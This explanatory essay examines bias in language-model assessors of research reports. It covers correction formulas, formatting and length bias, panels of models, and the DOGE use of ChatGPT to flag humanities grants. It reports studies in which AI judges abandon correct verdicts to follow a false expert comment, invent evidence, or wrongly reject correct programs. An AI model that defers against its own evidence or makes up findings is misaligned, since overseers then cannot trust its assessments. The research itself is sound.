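corrected average = model's average on all documents + average of (human − model) on the labelled sample

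Suppose theme A contains only studies of benefit and theme B only studies of harm, and the model's average scores for them are 6.3 and 5.8. In the labelled samples, people score studies of benefit 0.2 points lower than the model does and studies of harm 0.3 points higher. Correcting for these differences brings both averages to 6.1.

This method works best when the model's errors are fairly constant. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and there are 100 human labels per theme. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 0.33 points, compared with 0.42 for the human scores alone. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0, the margin grows to about 0.58, and the foundation would do better to use only the human scores. Some versions of the method avoid this loss of precision by estimating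 from the data how much weight to give the model's scores.

The same method applies to pass rates. The model passes 2 points too many studies on theme A and 5 points too few on theme B, so subtracting 2 points from its pass rate for A and adding 5 to its rate for B gives 40% for both. But Lee and colleagues point out that this method can fail when the labelled documents come from a different collection. Suppose the staff reuse last year's labels for theme B, from a batch in which 60% of the studies deserved to pass. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would have passed 50% of that batch, 10 points too few. Adding 10 points to this year's 35% gives 45%, whereas the formula based on sensitivity and specificity still gives 40%.

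That formula works only if the error rates stay the same. They could change if this year's deserving studies were closer to the borderline, or if the developer had updated the model. A new random sample from the archive itself avoids both problems.

### Wrong conclusions from model-labelled data

Baumann and colleagues tested how often conclusions change when researchers replace human labels with a model's. They took 37 labelling tasks from published datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left- or right-wing. Eighteen models, each given several prompts, produced 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, first with the human labels and then with the models'.

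When GPT-4o's labels replaced human labels, 26% of the differences that had not been significant became significant. Of those that had been significant, 32% lost significance and 4% changed sign. Baumann and colleagues call such errors "LLM hacking", whether or not they are intentional, and put the overall risk at 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. This risk is the average of the error rates for differences that were not significant on the human labels and for those that were (26% and 36% for GPT-4o), so it isn't the share of all conclusions that were wrong.

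Random errors would mostly hide real differences. When the researchers assigned labels at random, they found a significant result for only 8% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and they missed 93% of the real differences. GPT-4o's much higher false-positive rate suggests that it made errors more often in some groups of texts than in others, as in the archive.

Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one task about the content of essays, some labels had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false positives and false negatives) of 93%, yet the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50%. The risk was also not significantly related to how well human annotators agreed on a task. So even if human assessors agree with each other, or the model usually agrees with them, the foundation can't assume that a comparison between themes is safe.

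Human labels helped most when the researchers used them alone. With 100 labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%. Combining human labels with uncorrected model labels left it at 30% to 38%. One correction method brought it down to the intended 5%, but the corrections also increased the share of real differences that tests missed by up to 60 percentage points. A valid correction often leaves too much uncertainty to detect any difference, as the wide interval for the archive illustrates.

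These rates probably overstate the problem in some respects. Baumann and colleagues treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct, so if those labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels gave 0.04, they counted the model as wrong. False positives were most common close to the significance threshold, where they reached nearly 70%, but they remained frequent far from it. The models are also from the GPT-4o generation or earlier. However, the rates may understate the problem for an archive of research studies, because the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, and such an archive would contain many of these cases.

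Being able to choose the model and prompt also gives an analyst many chances to find a significant difference. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. A foundation that rewrites its prompt until the pass rates "look right" could produce such a difference by accident, so it should settle on the prompt before it compares the themes.

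*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that reports state whether the figures are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether the groups had separate error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. For the archive, the foundation could write: "The model passed 42% of studies of benefit and 35% of studies of harm. After correction with 100 blind human judgements per theme, both rates are 40%, and the difference lies between −13 and +13 points." The raw figures alone would mislead readers by suggesting a difference between the themes that disappears after correction.

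### Agreement on different grounds

A model can also reach the same verdicts as people by attending to different things. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared three models' judgements with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news outlets on matters such as editorial standards, transparency and how they correct mistakes. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B classified 2,302 outlets as reliable or unreliable, using text from the outlets' home pages. The prompt didn't define reliability.

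The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did less well on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini called a third of them unreliable. The keywords the models gave for their decisions included "local news" and "neutral tone" for reliable outlets, and "deep state", "fake news" and the names of Trump and Biden for unreliable ones. A correction policy is hard to find on a home page, so the models seem to have relied on topics and tone that usually accompany reliable or unreliable reporting.

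This would explain why all three models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. An outlet that follows strict editorial standards but writes a lot about Trump uses much the same vocabulary as an unreliable one. A high overall agreement rate hid this differential error.

The evidence on why the models reached their verdicts is weaker than the evidence on their errors. The keywords a model gives to justify a verdict may not name what influenced it. NewsGuard's staff also had more information than a home page provides, so some disagreement was unavoidable. The comparison by political leaning used samples of 40 outlets per group, because the smallest group had only 40. The researchers repeated the sampling 10,000 times, but this did not increase the number of outlets in that group.

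A model that matches human ratings on one set of documents may fail on another. For example, it might match human ratings of "strength of evidence" because good studies tend to contain the words "randomised" and "preregistered". It would then agree with people on the archive but fail on reports whose writers had learned to use those words. The foundation can test for this by planting a serious flaw in a study's design while keeping the vocabulary, as Dycke and Gurevych did with research papers.

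### When people are the worse standard

All of these corrections assume that the human verdicts are correct. If the assessors are biased, the corrected figures will have the same bias. Suppose that the assessors fail a tenth of the deserving studies of harm because they find the subject unwelcome. They would then pass 36% of theme B instead of 40%, and a correction based on their labels would raise the model's figure only from 35% to 36%. The foundation would report a false gap of 4 points as if a human check had confirmed it.

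Human judgements can also be biased or miss flaws. ScienceBlog's *AI Ready to Revolutionize Scientific Gatekeeping as Peer Review Crisis Looms* (2025) describes an editorial in which Bauchner, a former medical journal editor, cites a comparison of review methods. Reviewers who knew who the authors were gave better ratings to papers from richer countries and from countries with higher proficiency in English. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers found only 27% of the flaws planted in papers about clinical trials. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on a recent preprint, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the flaws in the same papers.

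That comparison is somewhat unfair, as the computer scientist Nihar Shah remarked, because a model doesn't stop looking for flaws. Nobody had told the human reviewers to find every flaw, and many may have stopped after finding one that justified rejection. A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. Still, on a criterion such as "the study describes how it assigned participants to groups", a current model may well be a better judge than a tired reader.

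Human judgements also vary from person to person. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) checked whether a model's disagreement with human annotators depended on who the annotators were. In two of three datasets, it hardly did. In the third, with one type of prompt, the model disagreed with 38% of Black annotators' labels but only 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. A model could therefore look more or less accurate when compared with a panel from one group than with a mixed panel.

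The foundation can limit the damage by using human judgements only where it needs them. Tests with paired versions don't require a verdict on the document's merit, and tests with planted flaws have known answers. If a criterion can be broken down into checkable facts, two people can look them up and settle disagreements from the text. Overall merit has no answer apart from what informed people would conclude after careful reading. Human judgement is therefore the best available standard for it, and the foundation can improve that judgement by blinding the judges and giving them time and a clear rubric.

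#### Reviews written by people and by a model

King and Worthington (2026) go further in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, arguing that models now write better reviews than people. They used 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen academics to comment on papers before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better.

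Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 100% of pairs. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

The difference of 13 points is not a reliable measure of the model's bias towards AI text. If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95% even if all 30 were independent. They weren't, because the editors read the same pairs, and the four dissenting verdicts could come from two unusual pairs or one unusual editor. The model had also chosen the AI review every time, so any disagreement with the editors had to make it look biased towards AI text.

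A result of 100% is also ambiguous. GPT-5.5 would produce it if the AI reviews were always better, or if it always preferred text written by a model. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review even when an editor preferred the human one. Measured against the editors' choices, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the correction formula has a denominator of zero and can't estimate how often the AI reviews were better. The same problem arises with any judge that always chooses the same side.

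The editors' verdicts are therefore better evidence for King and Worthington's claim than the model's unanimous ones, even though there are few of them. They show that language models aren't the only judges that prefer AI reviews, but not why the editors preferred them. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges didn't see the papers and may have rewarded the form of a review over its scholarship. He also says the study had no test to separate the two. That isn't quite fair, because King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They report that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

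Length could be part of the explanation. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), AI reviews covered more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised than a single human review did, but the advantage largely disappeared after the analysis adjusted for length. King and Worthington cite two other direct comparisons with conflicting results. In one, on 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, human reports made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, on 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors who didn't know the source of the reviews rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

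The study also didn't measure what the foundation needs, because rapidPeer asks its reviewers for comprehensive, constructive advice and tells them not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a particular standard. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, therefore sees the result as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, and thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor. A model could list weaknesses more usefully than a human reviewer for every study in the archive and still fail twice as many deserving studies of harm as deserving studies of benefit.

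## Reducing bias through the design of the assessment

Statistical correction can reduce bias in a conclusion about a whole archive, but not in the score of a single report. To make individual scores less biased, the foundation has to change the assessment itself. The simplest changes remove material from the prompt, while others need more runs, more models or special training. Each change reduces the bias from only some cues, and several increased other errors in tests.

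### Removing cues before the assessment

If the prompt doesn't contain the institute's name, the name can't raise the score. Removing a cue is safer than telling the model to ignore it, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model follows an instruction. The staff should therefore remove names, earlier scores and colleagues' comments from the prompt unless the criterion needs them.

Even a casual comment can change a model's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* had models judge whether another AI agent had completed a task, such as sorting files or fixing code. The models judged each task first without a comment and then with one that contradicted their first verdict. Comments from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work still overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. A comment had roughly half as much effect in the middle of the agent's record as in the general instructions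 or at the end of the prompt. A favourable review quoted in the reading report's foreword could therefore still affect the score after staff have deleted their own notes.

However, earlier opinions are sometimes right. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a wrong verdict, a contradicting comment from an expert led it to the right one in 30% of cases. Staff can keep some of this benefit by comparing the earlier assessment with the model's after the model has finished.

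Formatting is another cue that the staff can make the same for every report. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias in five assessing models. One test used 50 pairs of chatbot answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. The formatted answer's share of verdicts exceeded the plain one's by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for GPT-4o. Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, whereas four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

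Claude always chose the formatted answer for mathematics and factual questions but showed no overall preference for creative writing. Each subject had only ten questions, but a preference that varies by subject could make a model look biased towards certain themes. Soumik recommends giving all texts the same formatting but did not test the effect. When doing this, the staff would need to keep the results tables, because these contain evidence.

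### Assessing in both orders

Running each comparison in both orders balances out a preference for the first or second position, but not the effect of an institute's name, because the name stays with its report in either order.

Soumik tested this on 400 comparisons of chatbot answers and recorded a tie whenever the two runs disagreed. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the human one. The last column gives the results of using both orders together with the five-criterion rubric and step-by-step reasoning.

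| Assessing model | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

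After correction for multiple tests, only three of the 20 changes remained significant: the full combination for both Claude and Gemini Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude. Gemini Flash reached the highest agreement, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost per comparison.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean less bias. People had called 24% of these comparisons a tie, but with the plain prompt the four models other than Claude did so in only 3% or 4% of cases. Running both orders raised their share to between 13% and 21%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models calling ties at a rate closer to people's.

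On a second set of 200 comparisons, one answer was clearly better and the other was superficially appealing, so a tie was always wrong. Running each comparison in both orders lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The full combination, which had helped Llama on the first set, cut its accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Two conflicting verdicts therefore don't prove that the reports are equally good, and the foundation could ask a person to decide.

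There is still good reason to check both orders when a model compares two answers. Soumik concludes that order bias is now negligible, because the models hardly favoured either position when both answers were identical. But a model can pass that test and still have order bias. The models that Zheng and colleagues studied in 2023 also recognised identical answers as ties, yet often changed their verdict when the order of two different answers changed. In Soumik's data, running both orders added between 33 and 69 ties per model, though noise could explain some of them.

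### Splitting the criterion into questions

The foundation could ask the model whether the reading report describes a comparison group, how many schools left before the final test, and whether the main result has a confidence interval, instead of asking for "strength of evidence, 1 to 10". The model would quote the sentence that supports each answer so that staff could look it up in the report.

The staff should also decide in advance how the answers determine the score. For example, a report might lose two points if more than 15% of the schools left. Otherwise, the model could call the same loss minor in one report and serious in another. Even with a fixed rule, a cue can still influence any answer that requires judgement, and the questions may miss a serious flaw that nobody anticipated.

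It is unclear from the available tests how well this works. In Soumik's study, the rubric covered broad qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and the models chose the winner separately from their scores on these qualities. On the first set, using the rubric changed the models' agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. On the second set, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points.

Requiring evidence did little to protect correct verdicts in *Grounded but Not Immune*. A confident comment from an expert overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, and still overturned 16% when the model had to list the requirements and cite evidence for each. Requiring evidence also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that were corrected from 30% to 19%. In another test, a second pass reversed any "fail" verdict that didn't cite a specific failure. This also lowered the share of correct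 verdicts overturned only to 16%, but it kept nearly all the useful corrections.

#### More analysis can change the bias

Asking the assessing model for more analysis can strengthen its preference for longer answers. Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers without adding facts. In the table, +0.40 means that verdicts favoured the longer answer 40 percentage points more often than the shorter one.

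| Assessing model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Both orders, rubric and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The combination that most improved agreement with people also shifted four of the five models' preferences towards longer answers. With 50 pairs, the smaller differences could be due to chance. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was also shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one. Still, subtracting points for length might improve Llama's scores and make Claude's worse under the plain prompt.

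A longer answer can also be better. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, every model chose the complete version at least 88% of the time with the plain prompt.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found a different problem when they asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. There were more than 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and, if the verdict was no, a corrected program. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs in one set of tasks.

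| Assessing model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation with the verdict increased false rejections for three models and reduced them for two. Also asking for a correction raised the false-rejection rate above the verdict-only rate for all five models on all three sets of tasks. In nearly every case, the models also accepted fewer faulty programs, but this didn't make up for the extra rejections. GPT-4o's overall error rate on the set in the table rose from about 14% to 37%.

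These prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation itself couldn't have changed the verdict. The third prompt asked for reasons and repairs only if the verdict was "no", and this wording may have suggested that the program had faults. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for false rejections and found that 48% were unsupported claims about faulty logic and 14% relied on requirements that weren't in the task.

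The foundation should therefore be careful about asking for a score and a list of improvements in the same prompt. It can ask for evidence on both sides and then a score, and request advice for the report's authors in a separate conversation. Unlike programs, research reports have no definite right answer, so the foundation would need to test whether separating the requests changes its scores.

### Telling the model to ignore a cue

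A warning is easy to add and can apply to material that the staff can't remove. In the anchoring study, a warning about earlier scores failed on one summary but largely worked for messages with a wrong label. A warning worked better in *Grounded but Not Immune*, which told the model that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and to reach its own conclusion. With this instruction, the expert's comment overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%.

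With the same warning, the comment corrected only 12% of the model's wrong verdicts, compared with 30% without it. Suppose the model would get 80 of 100 cases right without a comment, and that every comment contradicts its first verdict. It would then get about 72 right without the warning and 78 with it. If the model would get fewer than about 58 right without a comment, the warning would reduce the number of correct verdicts.

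The researchers wrote the warning knowing which cue they would use, so it probably worked better than a general instruction would. The foundation can't name a cue it hasn't discovered. A warning about a known cue still leaves that cue in the prompt, so the staff should repeat the test with paired versions and check that the difference has disappeared.

### Using several models

A panel can reduce bias if its members make different mistakes. Suppose that the institute's name makes each of three models wrongly pass 20% of weak reports, and that the foundation passes a report when at least two models do. If the models make these mistakes independently, the panel's error rate is

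3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the panel wrongly passes 10.4% of the weak reports. If all three models are wrong about the same reports, it still passes 20%. The panel makes matters worse when each model is wrong more often than not. With independent errors of 60%, the majority would be wrong 64.8% of the time.

How much a panel dilutes a preference also depends on whether its models lean the same way. With the plain prompt, Soumik's five models had an average length preference of +0.18, because the preferences of Claude and GPT-4o partly offset those of the other three. All five preferred formatted text, with an average preference of +0.53. A panel of these models would therefore dilute the length bias much more than the formatting bias.

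Measurements of shared errors suggest that panels are worth far fewer independent opinions than their size implies. If every pair of models has the same error correlation ρ, then n models are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

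Models can share errors because an item is difficult or because the answer key is wrong, so a high correlation doesn't prove that they share a bias. But the nine models also tended to choose "contradiction" wrongly. That label was correct for only 16.5% of all items, yet wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the mistakes on the items that all nine got wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that the votes of ten open-weight models, even when unanimous, carried only as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. Treating the ten votes as independent understated the variance of their average by a factor of about 2.85, which would make a confidence interval about 40% too narrow.

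Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Using different models still helped, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their training seed. The foundation should therefore choose panel members by testing each one with the same paired reports, because two models that respond to a cue in opposite ways may be more useful together than five that respond the same way.

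### Training a model against known biases

Developers can also train an assessing model on examples in which a cue points to the wrong answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* did this for twelve types of cue, including length, formatting, assertive or emotional tone, flattery, unnecessary citations, and statements of gender or race. Its test set, JudgeBiasBench, contains 4,504 pairs of answers whose quality people had already compared. The researchers added cues favouring the worse answer and measured how many correct verdicts became wrong.

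That share was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of eleven models that give verdicts in words, and 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained for assessment. Training a model for assessment therefore doesn't guarantee that it resists bias. The measure also includes noise. For Claude, 384 verdicts changed from right to wrong but 291 changed from wrong to right, so the net loss was about 2% of the pairs.

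The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B with and without examples of the cues. The last column shows agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench, a separate test of general judgement.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Correct verdicts that became wrong | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained as an assessor | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Trained without cue examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
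| Trained with cue examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |

The cue examples roughly halved the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. They also lowered agreement on all four general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points compared with the same training without them. Using as many cue examples as ordinary ones gave no further protection and lowered agreement on one of these tests from 61.6% to 53.2%.

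The model trained on cue examples was more accurate when the cues were present. A model that ignored them should have been about equally accurate with and without them. The training examples had consistently attached the cues to worse answers or used them to favour those answers, so the model may have learned to count the cues against an answer. If so, it could mark down a sound report for using confident language. The rewriting may also have made some worse answers easier to recognise, although the untrained model's accuracy fell on the same pairs. Adding the same cues to the better answers would help show whether the training had reversed the bias.

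The researchers report the effect of training for all the cues combined, not for each one. They also trained and tested the model on the same twelve types, so the result doesn't show whether the training protects against other types. The foundation would need an open-weight model, many examples and a lot of computing power to repeat the training. A ready-made assessor could be useful, but it would need the same tests as any other model.

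### Giving the model tools

A model with access to software and databases can recalculate the averages in the reading report or check whether a cited study exists. These checks can correct plain errors, but they don't ensure that the model will base its verdict on what it finds.

In the main experiment of *Grounded but Not Immune*, four models could run code, search databases and inspect files before giving a verdict. A confident but false comment attributed to an expert overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks. To reduce noise, the researchers used the majority verdict from three runs with the comment and the majority verdict from three runs without it.

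In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a comment, the model confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work. Given an expert's comment that the agent had failed, it found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and failed the work. More evidence wouldn't have solved this problem, because the model had already found all the records.

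Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, classified the harmful changes and attributed 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's to this kind of deference. The two open-weight models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. The Claude models also changed their verdicts more often in longer investigations, though the longer tasks may have been harder.

Tools work better when a fixed procedure decides how their results affect the verdict. Whenever a model rejected a program, Jin and Chen ran both the original and the model's proposed correction. If the original passed the tests and the correction changed nothing or introduced a fault, their software reversed the rejection. On the tasks in the table above, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but four of the five models accepted a slightly larger share of the faulty programs.

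Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the software ran the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs are supposed to pass. No equivalent test can establish how strong the evidence in a reading report is. The foundation could still let software check the arithmetic and apply the foundation's scoring rule to the results. Web access may be counterproductive, because searching for the report's title could reveal the institute's name, which the staff had removed.

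### Remedies for themes and framings

Deleting names and earlier scores, or swapping the order of two reports, changes only what surrounds the text, so it can't remove a model's preference for optimistic findings or for research on technology.

The clearest evidence on framing comes from Yun and colleagues' experiment with medical abstracts, in which telling models to look for spin before rating a treatment removed about two-thirds of the spin's effect. In Soumik's study, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. Both remedies left a large part of the bias in place. Training against biased tone is promising, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* doesn't report separate results for assertive or emotional language after training.

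None of these experiments tested a remedy for thematic bias. Specific questions with a fixed scoring rule are a reasonable first choice, since they leave less room for a general impression of the subject to influence the score. The foundation can test them by running the old and new prompts on invented reports that differ in theme but have equally strong evidence. It should also include versions with a planted flaw to check that the scores still depend on the evidence.

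## How biased assessments become accepted conclusions

Any bias left in the reading report's score carries into a decision. The foundation compares the score with a pass mark, adds the result to a list and later writes a sentence such as "the programme has adequate evidence behind it". Each step discards information needed to notice the bias.

### From a score to a sentence

Suppose a report deserves a 5.8, its institute's name adds 0.4 points and the pass mark is 6. The report passes with 6.2, and the record shows the same "pass" as it would for a 9. A small bias can change many results if scores cluster near the pass mark. If scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 point, half the reports pass without the bias, and 66% pass when the bias adds 0.4 points to every score.

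If the foundation instead funds the ten highest-ranked reports, a bias also harms reports that don't contain the cue. A report from an unknown institute can drop from tenth to eleventh place because a famous name raised another report's score. Its own score may be accurate, so checking it wouldn't reveal the bias. The ranking also doesn't show how close the two reports' scores were.

A summary such as "35% of the studies of harm met the standard" leaves out the individual scores and the model's error rates, so a false difference between two themes can end up in a policy paper. A director who reads the paper doesn't see the prompt, the text the model received or the number of runs, so she can't tell a careful assessment from one based on a single run.

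The final report may then state that "our review found adequate evidence", and most readers will assume that a person did the review. Another funder may cite that sentence or paste it into a prompt when assessing the same programme. As the experiments on earlier scores showed, including it in the prompt can influence the second verdict, and the two funders would then seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

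### The cancelled humanities grants

A US court case documents most of these steps. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums, archives and other recipients. The fullest account is the federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), which draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

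In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed, and to stop funding "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or "N/A".

On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Neither man had administered grants or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

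Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked N/A. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", give an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

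ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* that ChatGPT also answered yes for new heating and air conditioning at a North Carolina museum, with the explanation that better preservation would help give diverse audiences access to the collection.

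Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that listed grants for termination, where the explanations became each grant's "DEI Rationale". The prompt also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", according to the list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organisations that sued. Whatever Fox's reason, the instruction made the answers look less like replies about a short description and more like findings about a grant.

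Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April, he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale "makes clear that there is no DEI component", but acknowledged that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and sent them under McDonald's name. The version McMahon reproduces said that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and referred to the President's agenda. It mentioned neither ChatGPT nor the rationale for the individual grant, so a recipient could not point out that the model had misread the project.

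At first, even the court couldn't see the model's role, because none of the 27 documents the government submitted as the record of its decision mentioned ChatGPT. The prompt and the answers came out only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

#### How many grants did ChatGPT flag?

The published counts describe different stages of the process.

| Number of grants | What it counts | Source |
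|---|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants on the list that Cavanaugh sent to McDonald on 12 March | McMahon |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT | American Council of Learned Societies |
| 1,057 | Descriptions for which ChatGPT answered yes | Rogelberg |
| About 1,477 | Grants on the lists "to cancel" | McMahon |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that survived | McMahon |

Rogelberg gives the number of descriptions as 1,163, probably because she counted the heading row of a spreadsheet whose answers end in row 1,163. She also puts the number of surviving grants at exactly 42. Her figure of 1,057 does not appear in the court's account of the process.

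The "to cancel" lists contain more grants than ChatGPT assessed because they also include grants the staff had flagged. Together with the 40 or so grants that were not cancelled, they total about 1,517, roughly 355 more than Fox gave to ChatGPT. Most of these 355 were presumably grants the staff had rated low, medium or high.

If ChatGPT answered yes 1,057 times, it answered no about 105 times. Only about 40 grants were kept, so at least 60 of those 105 were apparently cancelled despite the "no". This fits other evidence that DEI wasn't the only reason for the cuts. One NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh also wanted to cancel grants that didn't match the new administration's priorities, and McDonald wrote that they wanted to reduce the deficit. The "DEI Rationale" column therefore makes the model's answers look more decisive than they were.

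#### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment right to free speech and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants.

The government had argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the President's orders and reduced spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). It also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification of grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied, in a passage quoted by the SDNY Blog, that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

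She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. The appeal could change the legal outcome, but the wording of the prompt is not in dispute.

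### Three separate faults

Most of what went wrong in this case didn't depend on the model's preferences.

The prompt didn't define DEI, and the words "relate at all" set an extremely low bar. A study of the Uyghurs concerns an ethnic and religious minority, so "yes" is a defensible answer to the question Fox asked. McDonald apparently had a narrower idea of DEI. When a lawyer showed him one flagged grant, he said he had no basis to conclude that the money would advance a social or political view he associated with DEI. Even a perfectly accurate model can't determine which meaning is intended if the prompt doesn't specify it.

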